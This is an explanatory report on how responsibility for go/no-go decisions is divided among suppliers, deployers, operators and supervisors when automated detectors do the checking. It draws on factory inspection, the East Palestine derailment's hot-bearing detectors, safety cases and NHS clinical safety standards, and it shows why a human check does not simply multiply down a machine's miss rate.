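# Allocating responsibility for go/no-go decisions based on automated data

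## Who takes part in a go/no-go decision and what each can answer for

A go/no-go decision is a choice between letting something proceed and stopping it. Quality staff decide whether to release a drug batch, signallers whether to clear a train, radiologists whether to pass a scan as normal, police officers whether to make an arrest, commanders whether to approve a strike, and companies whether to release an AI model. In many of these decisions, a machine now does the recognising or classifying, and a person approves based on its output.

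Several parties take part in the same decision. The operator receives the automated result and acts on it or recommends action. The supervisor authorises the decision or answers for the operator's work. Both usually work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The supplier builds or provides the system and may never see the items it checks. When a bad batch is released or a good one is scrapped, the person who signed the form is the easiest to identify, but that person may not have been able to prevent the error.

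### From the camera to the signature

In factory inspection, it is easy to see what each party does. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell at Silverline, a Turkish maker of kitchen appliances, that inspects the glass and metal surfaces of kitchen hoods. One camera follows each hood along the conveyor. When a hood has stood still in front of a robot arm for more than three seconds, the arm moves a second camera along a programmed path over the hood and streams the images to a server, where a neural network classifies regions of the surface as defective or acceptable. About half a second after the camera captures a frame, any flagged region appears on the operator's screen with an audible alert. The operator looks at the flagged regions and accepts or rejects the hood.

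Their account ends with the operator. Before goods leave a factory, a supervisor normally has to release them, often from the records and without seeing the goods. The Silverline cell stores timestamped measurements and shows them in tables and charts on a dashboard, and a supervisor would have to rely on records of this kind.

The operator's part takes seconds, and other people have already made most of the choices that shape it. In a cell of this kind, they make those choices roughly as follows.

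| Step | What someone has to choose | Who chooses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera, lens, lighting, the path of the arm | Supplier, with the deployer's agreement | At installation |
| Classification | Training images, what counts as a defect, the threshold | Supplier | Months earlier, with adjustments on site |
| Display | Which results reach the screen, and in what form | Supplier | Months earlier |
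| Staffing | How many people work at the station, and at what pace | Deployer | At installation |
| Check | Accept or reject this hood | Operator | In seconds |
| Release | Ship the goods or hold them | Supervisor | At the end of a batch or shift |

The choices made at installation affect how well the system works. At Silverline, the factory's overhead lights reflected off the glass and metal, which hurt the network's performance. The engineers added and moved lights, fitted a polarising lens and retrained the network on images taken under the new lighting. The arm could not reach some surfaces, so they moved the camera platform and planned a new path. An operator who arrives a year later does not see these choices, only whether there is a flag on the screen.

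The threshold, the score at which the system switches from reporting "go" to reporting "stop", is even harder to see. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that it sits inside the algorithm and can reflect how serious the designers consider each kind of error, which may differ from the operator's view. An operator who would rather stop ten sound hoods than ship a cracked one may be working with a detector that somebody tuned for the opposite preference.

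After these adjustments, the defect detector agreed with a reference inspection about 85% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms, in which the system stops something that should have passed. On white hoods, for example, the network misclassified the control panel's backlit icons as damage. Ünal and colleagues judged 85% acceptable for a pilot because the operator visually verifies every flagged region. That is a good argument about false alarms, but it doesn't apply to misses, in which the system passes something that should have been stopped, because nothing prompts the operator to check a region without a flag. Eye-tracking also recorded an 82% drop in the number of times operators looked at the product, and the station went from three operators to one. The drop counts as a success because reducing eye strain was a central aim of the design, but it also gives a rough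 idea of how much of the operator's evidence now comes from the screen.

### The four stages of information processing

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out engineers' standard framework for describing this division of labour and deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Its four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

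In the hood cell, the camera acquires the data and the network analyses it, both without human involvement. The operator is formally responsible for the decision, after which the hood moves on or comes off the line. Alarms in industrial control rooms and medical equipment divide the work in the same way. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of hospital software, applies the same stages to checking a patient's list of medicines, where acquiring means gathering the medication data, analysing means finding discrepancies, and deciding means resolving them.

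The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation on a screen often rests on a series of steps and decisions the system has already taken. Software has selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them before any person is involved. If the operator then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the decision is in effect automated, even though a person formally made it.

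Handing over the early stages also changes what the person can do at the later ones. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that people's workload falls and their routine performance improves as machines take on more of the work and more of its later stages. But people also become less aware of the situation and perform worse when the automation fails and they have to take over. At Silverline, several operators told interviewers that they felt less engaged once the robots took over part of the task and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

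### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases describe the person's role in the third stage. With a human in the loop, nothing proceeds until a person approves it, while with a human on the loop, the action proceeds unless a person stops it. Douer and Meyer, who use an automated weapon as their example, note that the person can overrule the machine under both arrangements, and that the only real difference is whether the person must actively respond for the choice to be carried out. If a phone call distracts the operator for a minute and they do nothing, the hoods wait if the operator is in the loop but are shipped if the operator is on the loop.

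Neither phrase describes how carefully the person checks the output. Under the definitions in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop because the output cannot take effect without it, even if they approve five hundred items in a row without reading them. This seems the right way to use the term, since it separates how the process is structured from how well it works, but it makes "we have a human in the loop" a much weaker assurance than it sounds. *Humanwashing* (2026) also criticises talk of loops for blurring the line between a person who controls a process and one who merely receives information about it.

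An operator can be both in the loop and on the loop at the same workstation. If every hood needs the operator's acceptance, the operator is in the loop for the hood as a whole. But a patch of glass without a flag passes by default, and the operator changes that outcome only by deciding, unprompted, to look there. The operator is therefore on the loop for that patch, whatever the procedure manual calls the role.

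### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for a wrong decision?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety in the sense that it was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense that he caused it, although he maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and storms can also be responsible in this sense. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

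Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, turn these senses into conditions that an investigator could check.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a post. A machine can have tasks, but only people and institutions can have duties.

Causal responsibility can be defined as a yes-or-no matter or as a matter of degree. Porter and colleagues use a yes-or-no definition, under which someone is causally responsible if their action was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Douer and Meyer measure how much the person's own contribution determined the outcome. The graded definition is more useful for go/no-go decisions because nearly everyone in the chain meets the yes-or-no definition.

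Legal responsibility, or liability, is an obligation to pay compensation or be punished for harm. Moral responsibility, in the sense that makes blame fair, requires more: the person must have been a cause of the harm, had a practical chance to act otherwise, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or of the care others could expect.

The four kinds of responsibility can fall on four different parties. Suppose a plant like Silverline's ships a hood with a hairline crack in the glass, and the panel later breaks and cuts a customer. The supplier had trained the network on scratches and dents but not on cracks, so the system didn't flag the hood, and the operator accepted it. The production manager had read the supplier's warning that nobody had tested the system on cracks, but still cut the station from three inspectors to one. The operator has role responsibility because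 catching the crack was the operator's job. Causal responsibility, in the graded sense, lies mostly with the supplier, because this operator accepts almost anything that arrives without a flag. The customer would probably seek compensation from the company that made the hood. The manager is the most blameworthy, because the manager knew about the weakness and had a free choice.

The network missed the crack, but it appears in that list only as a cause. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in a test car, where software watches for pedestrians and a safety driver brakes when a warning comes. If the warning comes late, the driver brakes late. The software contributes to the collision but is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so any blame or liability at that end of the causal chain falls on the driver. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in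 this position a "moral crumple zone". Tracing the cause further back is hard because so many people and organisations contributed, including organisations that gathered the training data, volunteers who wrote open-source libraries and engineers who tested the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

Researchers mostly agree on how the senses of responsibility depend on one another. Porter and colleagues hold that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability. Ryan and colleagues note a legal exception, which is that an employer can be liable for what an employee did without having contributed to it. Having a duty is not sufficient for blame either. An operator whose job is to catch defects can miss one without deserving blame if nobody in that position could have caught it.

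### When the machine is the only source

That last possibility is the central difficulty with decisions of this kind. Douer and Meyer ask what a person is responsible for when all the information about an event comes through the system and the person has no independent source. The hood operator is fairly well placed, since they can bend down and look at the hood. A supervisor who releases a day's output from a dashboard has only what the cell recorded. If the network missed a crack, the dashboard shows a clean hood, and reading it more carefully will not reveal the crack.

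The signer also cannot count on the system to flag uncertain results. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), a study of printing defects on electric shavers, describes how a model trained on few samples may give a familiar label to a new kind of defect without indicating any uncertainty. The manufacturer can then either trust every automated result or pay for people to check by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983, in a passage that the EDPS quotes. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then give the operator what she called "an impossible task", which is to make sure the system is working.

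Douer and Meyer list other reasons a signer's duties can exceed their influence. The signer may lack the authority to act, or the system may be too opaque to control. Even a signer with full power to overrule the machine may make little difference to how things usually turn out.

The remedies that practitioners propose all start by giving people the means to carry out their duties. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, advises that people responsible for a task must have the authority to carry it out, displays that inform them and controls that let them intervene. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The hood operator meets the first condition because they can reject a hood. They meet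 the second for flagged regions, but for other regions only if they have time to look. The third and fourth depend largely on the deployer and on what happens to an operator who keeps slowing down the line.

The supervisor with the dashboard is worse off, and can honestly answer for less than signing implies. The supervisor can vouch that the cell ran, that an operator dealt with every flag, and that the operator had the training and time to do so. To vouch that the glass is sound, the supervisor would also need to know how often the detector misses a crack, on which products and under which lights, or have someone look at the glass.

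## Setting the threshold between go and stop

How often a detector misses a crack depends on how good the detector is and on where somebody set its threshold. The threshold applies to every item inspected afterwards. In the hood cell, a patch of glass that scores just under the threshold never appears on the operator's screen, so whoever set the threshold has in practice already passed it.

### Sensitivity and specificity

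Sensitivity is the share of defective items that the system flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it lets through. A system with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity misses 5% of the defective items and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Neither figure means much alone, since a system that flags everything has 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity.

Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other because the scores of sound and defective items overlap. A smear on good glass can score higher than a faint crack. A lower threshold catches the crack but also stops the hood with the smear, and a higher threshold passes both. Improving both rates at once takes a better detector or better images, such as those Silverline's engineers got by changing the lighting.

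### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 10,000 items come down a line and 20 are defective. With 95% sensitivity, the system flags 19 of the 20 and passes one. With 98% specificity, it also flags 2% of the 9,980 sound items, which is about 200. The operator sees about 219 flags, of which 19, or about 9%, are correct.

The cause is the base rate. Sound items outnumber defective ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are defects. If the factory improves its process until only two items in 10,000 are defective, fewer than 1% of the flags will be correct, even though the detector hasn't changed. A supplier who tests the same system on equal numbers of sound and defective items will find that about 98% of its flags are correct. That figure is accurate for the test, but the 9% applies to the flags the operator sees at work.

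An operator who meets ten false alarms for every real defect has good reason to expect the next flag to be false, and people in that position tend to respond less. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives the examples of intensive care units, where the many alarms that need no response lead to "alarm fatigue", and banks, where anti-fraud systems flag too many honest transactions. The effect on error rates can be large. If a detector flags 95% of real defects and the operator wrongly clears one in five of those, the line ships about five of every 20 defective items instead of one, and the combined sensitivity of detector and operator is 76%.

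This makes it hard to judge someone who ignored a warning. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its internal risk and operations systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether the resignation was justified, given how unreliable many warning systems are. It would help to know how many similar warnings the staff had received and how many had been real.

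### When to stop: the cost rule

A threshold that produces mostly false alarms may still be the right one. Let p be the probability that an item is defective, given everything known about it. Letting the item through has an expected cost of p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of passing a defect. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If correct decisions cost nothing extra, stopping is the cheaper choice when

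p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

This is a special case of choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which is how Douer and Meyer assume an operator chooses in their model.

If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the break-even probability of a defect is 1/501, or about 0.2%. In the example, a flagged item has a 9% chance of being defective, more than forty times the break-even point. The operator should therefore stop every flagged item, even though more than nine in ten are sound. An unflagged item has about a 0.01% chance of being defective and should go. An uninspected item has a 0.2% chance, so without the detector, shipping everything and holding everything would have almost the same expected cost.

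If a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, a flag alone does not justify stopping the item. The threshold also depends on what stopping involves. It can be low if stopping means a minute's inspection, because a false alarm then wastes little time, but it should be higher if stopping means scrapping the hood.

The 9% is an average over all the flagged items, some of which score far above the threshold. An item that only just crosses it is much less likely to be defective, and the cost rule applies to that item. The table shows the same detector's results at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of sound and defective items follow bell curves of equal width. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

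| Sound items flagged | False alarms per 10,000 items | Missed defects | Share of flags that are real | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 5.4 | 59% | about 120 | about 2,700 |
| 2% | 200 | 1.0 | 9% | about 220 | about 700 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 2% | about 1,000 | about 1,100 |

The first of the three settings is best for someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second is best for someone who thinks it is 500 times as bad. The operator would also like the first, since most of its flags are correct, but it lets through more than five times as many defects as the second.

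Every threshold implies a price for a miss relative to a false alarm, whether or not anyone worked it out. Rejecting the cost rule because the costs are unknown, or because pricing an injury is distasteful, therefore doesn't avoid setting a price. Under the table's assumptions, flagging 0.1% of sound items is the best setting only if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm. For 2% the ratio is about 230, and for 10% about 4,100. A rough estimate of the ratio is good enough. If the true ratio is 500, the setting that suits a ratio of 230 costs only about 9% more than the best one, while the setting that suits a ratio of five costs about four times as much.

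A more serious difficulty is that a detector's score is often not a probability. A score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of a defect. Before anyone applies the rule, somebody has to check how often items with a given score are defective on the line in question.

### Whose costs count

The deployer pays for false alarms immediately, in scrapped goods and idle lines. A miss may lead to a complaint, a recall or a compensation claim, but only later and sometimes never. A customer cut by the glass bears the injury and little or none of the cost of the stops. A deployer that counts only its own losses may in good faith arrive at a ratio of 20, when including customers' losses would give 500. In the table, that difference amounts to about four more defective items shipped in every 10,000.

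The supplier doesn't directly bear the consequences of a wrong "go" or a wrong "stop". It has a reason to avoid false alarms if it wants to keep the contract, because the buyer will notice them in the first week, but if it fears a lawsuit it has a reason to flag anything doubtful and leave the operator to decide.

Misses are also much harder to notice than false alarms. The operator clears about 200 false alarms per 10,000 items and can complain about each one. About one in 9,800 unflagged items is defective, so an inspector would have to examine roughly 29,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a single miss. Unless someone measures misses, for example by sending known defective items down the line, most of the evidence that reaches a manager will favour a higher threshold.

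### The detectors before East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated and failed on the 23rd car of a Norfolk Southern freight train, and 38 cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Some of them carried hazardous chemicals, including vinyl chloride. The train had passed three hot bearing detectors, which are trackside infrared sensors that measure the temperature of each passing bearing and compare it with the outside air temperature.

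The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, set out the readings in its final report of June 2024.

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above outside air | What the railroad's thresholds required of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F | Nothing |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F | Nothing |
| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F | Stop the train and remove the car |

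Norfolk Southern had set these thresholds itself, and no federal rule specified what they should be. A crew had to stop and inspect a bearing that was between 170°F and 200°F hotter than the outside air, or 115°F hotter than the other bearing on its axle. If a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the outside air, the alarm was critical and the crew had to take the car out of the train.

A remote analyst at the railroad's wayside desk also received data from the detectors, but the desk did not warn the crew after the Salem reading. The crew's first warning was the alarm from the third detector, a signal to slow down and stop. The engineer was already braking because of a train ahead and braked harder, but the train derailed before it could stop safely.

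The NTSB found that the failed bearing caused the derailment and that the crew did not receive adequate warning. It attributed the late warning partly to the detectors, whose readings were lower than the bearing's actual temperature, and partly to the railroad's procedures. NTSB's *Recommendation Report* (2025) lists the trackside monitoring systems' failure to diagnose the hot bearing in time as one of the safety issues. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, concluded from its own investigation that Norfolk Southern's procedures and inadequate staffing for passing detector information to the crew may have contributed (Progressive Railroading, 2024).

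The crew was responsible for running the train safely, but at Salem the threshold in effect determined whether they stopped. To stop there, they would have needed a reading that nobody gave them or a call from the analyst. Causal responsibility at that point lay largely with the people who had chosen the thresholds and staffed the analyst's desk.

One derailment doesn't prove that 170°F was the wrong threshold. It shows the harm a missed bearing can do, but not how many sound bearings run 103°F above the outside air on an ordinary day, and a railroad that stopped for all of them might stop a great many trains. Two other criticisms are stronger. The first is that a threshold based only on the latest reading doesn't account for the bearing's 65°F rise in the 11 miles before Salem. The second follows from the cost rule. A missed bearing does far more harm on a train carrying vinyl chloride than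 on one carrying gravel, so the vinyl chloride train should stop at a lower reading.

### What railroads and regulators have changed

The federal response has so far been mostly advice. *Trains* magazine's *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings* reports that in 2023 the agency encouraged railroads to evaluate their temperature thresholds and to consider analysing trends in detector data in real time. In a follow-up notice, FRA (2024) said that its assessment of Norfolk Southern had raised several concerns about how the railroad used its detectors. But the agency did not regulate where most detectors stood or how railroads operated and maintained them. More broadly, *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the FRA had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

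According to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, the railroads changed their own rules in July 2025 so that they must take a car out of service at a detector reading of 170°F, down from 200°F, if the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others. AAR's *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* (2026) says the new threshold balances earlier detection of overheating against the need to avoid "excessive false positives", because sound bearings can get very hot in sunny weather. The Salem reading of 103°F would still be below the threshold. Norfolk Southern's crews already had to stop and inspect at 170°F in 2023.

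The other change probably matters more. Each large railroad used to have its own algorithm for spotting a bearing that was heating up from one detector to the next. AAR reports that the six largest freight railroads now also run a common algorithm and have agreed to share its alerts. Such a rule could catch a bearing that goes from 38°F to 103°F in 11 miles. Whether it would have done so depends on how large a rise triggers an alert, and somebody has to set that threshold too.

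A bill pending in Congress would go further by requiring railroads to use these detectors and act on what they find. The Department of Transportation does not require the detectors or specify when a reading should stop a train, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, *The Railway Safety Act of 2026*. The bill would also require detectors every 15 miles instead of every 25, according to Senator Marshall's office in *Senator Marshall Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Improve Railway Safety*.

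Closer detector spacing would have helped at East Palestine. If the bearing heated up steadily after Salem, a detector 15 miles further on would have read about 220°F above the outside air, enough for a critical alarm. That alarm would have come about four miles before the last detector, or about five minutes earlier at the train's speed of just under 50 miles an hour. The reading would have been lower if the bearing heated faster as it failed, as bearings may do, but anything above 170°F would still have stopped the train.

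The bill has not become law. In July 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reported that the chair of a key Senate committee was leaning against attaching the rail safety measure to an extension of the highway bill. Its prospects improved after the November elections. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, called it "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

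### Who should own the threshold

Norfolk Southern set its own thresholds and also paid for every train it stopped. Most deployers are in the same position, but suppliers and operators are less suited to setting the threshold. The supplier knows how the detector's two error rates trade off, but not how common defects are in a particular plant or what they cost. The operator sees items one at a time, so the threshold with the fewest false alarms can look best. Only the deployer can find out the base rate and the costs, or adjust staffing and line speed to the number of flags.

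The deployer should therefore be responsible for the threshold, through a named manager who is accountable for misses as well as output. This should not be a production manager whose bonus depends on volume alone. Where misses harm outsiders, somebody else should also set a limit that the deployer may tighten but not loosen. The railroads' common algorithm works a little like this, since each railroad also uses its own algorithms, but the railroads agreed on the common one themselves. A regulator would be better placed to consider the harm to people who live beside the track.

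Who may change the threshold should depend on whether it is being raised or lowered. An operator should always be free to stop an unflagged item, but should not change the threshold. A shift supervisor could reasonably lower it for a few days after a bad delivery of glass, because the base rate of defects has gone up. The lower threshold needs a time limit, since moving from the table's second setting to its third adds about 800 false alarms per 10,000 items and, at the normal base rate, catches less than one more defect. Only the owner should be able to raise the threshold.

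The supplier should not be able to change the threshold remotely or update the software without the owner's approval. A retrained network gives the same crack a different score, so an unchanged threshold of 0.7 can let through more defects after an update.

Operators need some influence over the threshold too. An operator who must answer for shipped defects but has no such influence is in what Douer and Meyer call a "responsibility-authority double bind". A right to request a review and get a written answer would at least put the operator's warning on record.

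The record of a change should let an investigator reconstruct what the owner knew at the time. It should include the old and new settings, the software version, the date, and the names of the people who requested and approved the change. It should also include the expected number of false alarms and misses at both settings, the data behind those estimates, the assumed base rate, and the assumed costs and who bears them. It should give a date for checking the estimates against what happened on the line.

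Suppose the owner in the worked example wants fewer interruptions and raises the threshold so that the system flags 0.1% of sound items instead of 2%. The entry would show false alarms falling from 200 to 10 per 10,000 items and missed defects rising from one to about five. It would also show that the new setting is cheaper only if a miss costs less than about 43 times as much as a false alarm. An owner who believes that can sign the entry, and if a customer is later hurt, the investigator will know who accepted the roughly four additional missed defects and why.

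## What the supplier must prove and hand over

An owner who signs for a threshold needs estimates of the misses and false alarms it will produce, and most of those estimates have to come from the supplier. The supplier knows how it trained the detector and can test it on more defective items than one plant sees in a year, but it doesn't know how the deployer will light the station, how fast the line will run or who will sit at the screen. Safety engineers therefore have the supplier state what the system is for, test whether it does that job safely, and pass on the hazards it could not remove as conditions the deployer must meet.

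### Stating the intended use

A supplier of hood inspection cells might state that the cell is intended to find scratches, dents and cracks longer than five millimetres on white and black glass, under the lights installed with it, at up to 60 hoods an hour, with one trained operator who looks at every flagged region. Each phrase limits what the supplier has to prove. A deployer that runs grey glass through the cell, or 90 hoods an hour, can no longer rely on the supplier's tests and needs its own.

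EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for much the same in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. A company seeking approval should list the people who will use the system, their roles and responsibilities, and the training it assumes they have. It should also set out how the work divides between user and system, the conditions the system can operate in, and what happens when it performs badly. The training assumption is easy to overlook, but if the supplier ran its trials with experienced inspectors, the results may not carry over to a station the deployer staffs with temporary workers.

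This is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released the next version of its guidance for comment, which also covers systems that run with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026).

For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. Under it, engineers responsible for the whole vehicle analyse the hazards and assign safety requirements to the AI component. The component's developers must report back if the component fails a requirement or meets it only under some conditions. In a factory, the deployer likewise has to tell the supplier how many misses it can tolerate, which depends on the consequences of a miss, and the supplier has to tell the deployer where the detector falls short.

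### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for software that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

The vehicle's engineers start from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Using the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of signs on the road, they calculate that the software must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. They also limit false detections, since a car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. The developers turn these requirements into a testable score and list the conditions in which the software must reach it, including rain, fog, glare and partly hidden signs. People who took no part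 in development then assemble the final test images and add the hardest combinations, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

The assumptions deserve as much attention as the test results. In Hawkins's example, the training images were taken on German roads with a different camera from the car's. The developers removed the signs that UK roads don't use and judged the two cameras comparable. Both decisions seem reasonable, but someone who knows the cameras better might disagree, and can do so only if the safety case records the decisions.

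A safety case for a hood cell could look like the one below, which uses invented figures consistent with the earlier example of 20 defective items in 10,000.

| Part of the case | Content | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The cell and its operator together ship no more than two defective hoods in every 10,000 | Supplier and deployer |
| Argument | Of 20 defective hoods, the detector flags 95% and the operator stops 95% of those, so about 18 come off the line | Supplier, with the deployer checking |
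| Evidence on the detector | Results on hoods with known defects, for each colour of glass and kind of defect | Supplier |
| Evidence on the operator | A trial with known defective hoods mixed in among ordinary ones | Supplier first, then the deployer on its own line |
| Evidence on the base rate | Inspection and complaint records | Deployer |
| Assumptions | Lights, line speed, glass and software version match the test, and the operator has time for about 220 flags per 10,000 hoods | Deployer, for as long as the cell runs |

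If an operator tired of false alarms wrongly clears one flagged defect in five, as in the earlier example, the claim fails even though the detector works as the supplier promised. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole claim, and only the deployer can see all its parts.

Proving a detector's sensitivity also takes more testing than buyers may expect. A supplier whose detector catches 19 of 20 cracks can truthfully report 95% sensitivity, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, the supplier must test the detector on 59 defects without a miss. Finding that many at the natural defect rate would take about 29,500 hoods, so suppliers have good reason to damage hoods on purpose or collect old rejects. The deployer should ask which they did, because a crack made with a hammer may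 not look like one caused by a bad furnace. The supplier needs 59 defects for each condition the claim covers, so making the claim for white glass and black glass separately takes 118.

No standard sets how well a system must perform to be acceptable. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own argument that its system is good enough. The supplier writes most of that argument and wants the sale, which is an obvious weakness. Testing the system on images the developers never saw helps, and letting the deployer run it on its own goods before paying probably helps more.

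### Two safety cases in the English health service

The English health service has divided clinical safety work between suppliers and deployers since 2009. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use them. Each side writes its own clinical safety case, keeps a hazard log (a running list of what could harm patients and how those risks are controlled), and appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who reviews the work.

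*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) uses the term "transferred risk control measures" for precautions that the manufacturer relies on but only the deployer can take. These measures link the two safety cases and can make up a large part of the total. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, prepared under DCB0129, identified 34 potential hazards and classed nine as implementation issues.

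Both standards apply to software in a hospital's prescribing system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. One of the software's hazards might appear in the two logs as follows.

| | Manufacturer's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No warning appears because the patient's list of medicines is incomplete | Patients admitted at night have no checked list until morning |
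| Control | The screen shows when staff last checked the list | Doctors can't prescribe certain high-risk drugs until someone checks it |
| Condition passed on | The hospital must check the list on admission | – |
| Who reviews it | Manufacturer's clinical safety officer | Hospital's clinical safety officer |

The manufacturer didn't know about the night shift, so it could not have written the hospital's entry, and the hospital might not have thought to write it without the manufacturer's condition. This is the main advantage of keeping two logs, but it depends on the hospital seeing the manufacturer's safety case. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to share it. Shahidipour notes that ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, allows manufacturers to keep their risk files private and disclose only the remaining risks in the instructions, manual or label.

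The DCB standards don't cover every AI product. They exclude software embedded in a physical device, such as an X-ray machine, and standalone medical software that isn't part of a health IT system. A hospital that buys a standalone program for reading scans may therefore have no right under DCB0129 to see the supplier's safety case, and should ask for it in the contract.

The standards also have limited legal force. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, although Shahidipour calls a DCB0160 assessment mandatory. Parliament has since changed the law to allow standards that health bodies must comply with, from July 2025, and standards that also bind IT providers, from February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

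NHS England is revising the standards. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but thought current enforcement was inadequate. Every group identified important gaps, including the governance of AI, and participants also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. A public consultation, advertised on NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page, closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response explaining how the standards will change.

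### Why a human check cannot simply be multiplied in

Many safety cases rely on a person to catch what the machine misses. Suppose a detector misses 5% of defective items and an inspector working alone misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 0.5% get past both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed).

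The second factor equals 10% only if the items that the machine misses are no harder for the person than any others.

| How the person checks | Share of the machine's misses that the person also misses | Share of defects that get past both | Defects shipped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects everything, independently of the machine | 10% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Inspects everything, but finds the same items hard | 60% | 3% | 30 |
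| Sees only flagged items | 100% | 5% | 50 |

The machine's accuracy is the same in all three rows. An inspector with an overall miss rate of 10% could be in either of the first two, so a buyer can't tell which row applies from separate accuracy figures for the machine and the person. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about two automated readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. They would agree on a wrong answer 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but could do so up to 5% of the time.

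A modest correlation is enough to do most of the damage. If the two miss rates are p and q, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that gets past both is

pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

With miss rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.38 gives the 3% in the table. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and AI models spot synthetic images offered as legal evidence. It found a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.34 between human and AI performance on the same images. If their misses were correlated to that degree, our inspector and detector would together miss between 2.2% and 2.7% of defects, about five times as many as if the checks were independent. The correlation between AI models was 0.66 to 0.84. With misses correlated that strongly, two detectors that each miss 5% of defects would together miss about 3.4% to 4.2%, so buying a second AI would be a poor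 way to check the first.

Errors coincide partly because some items are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. In breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI. Errors can also coincide when one machine looks repeatedly at the same thing. A car that gets 20 frames of a stop sign doesn't get 20 independent chances to see it, because fog that hides the sign in one frame will usually hide it in the next.

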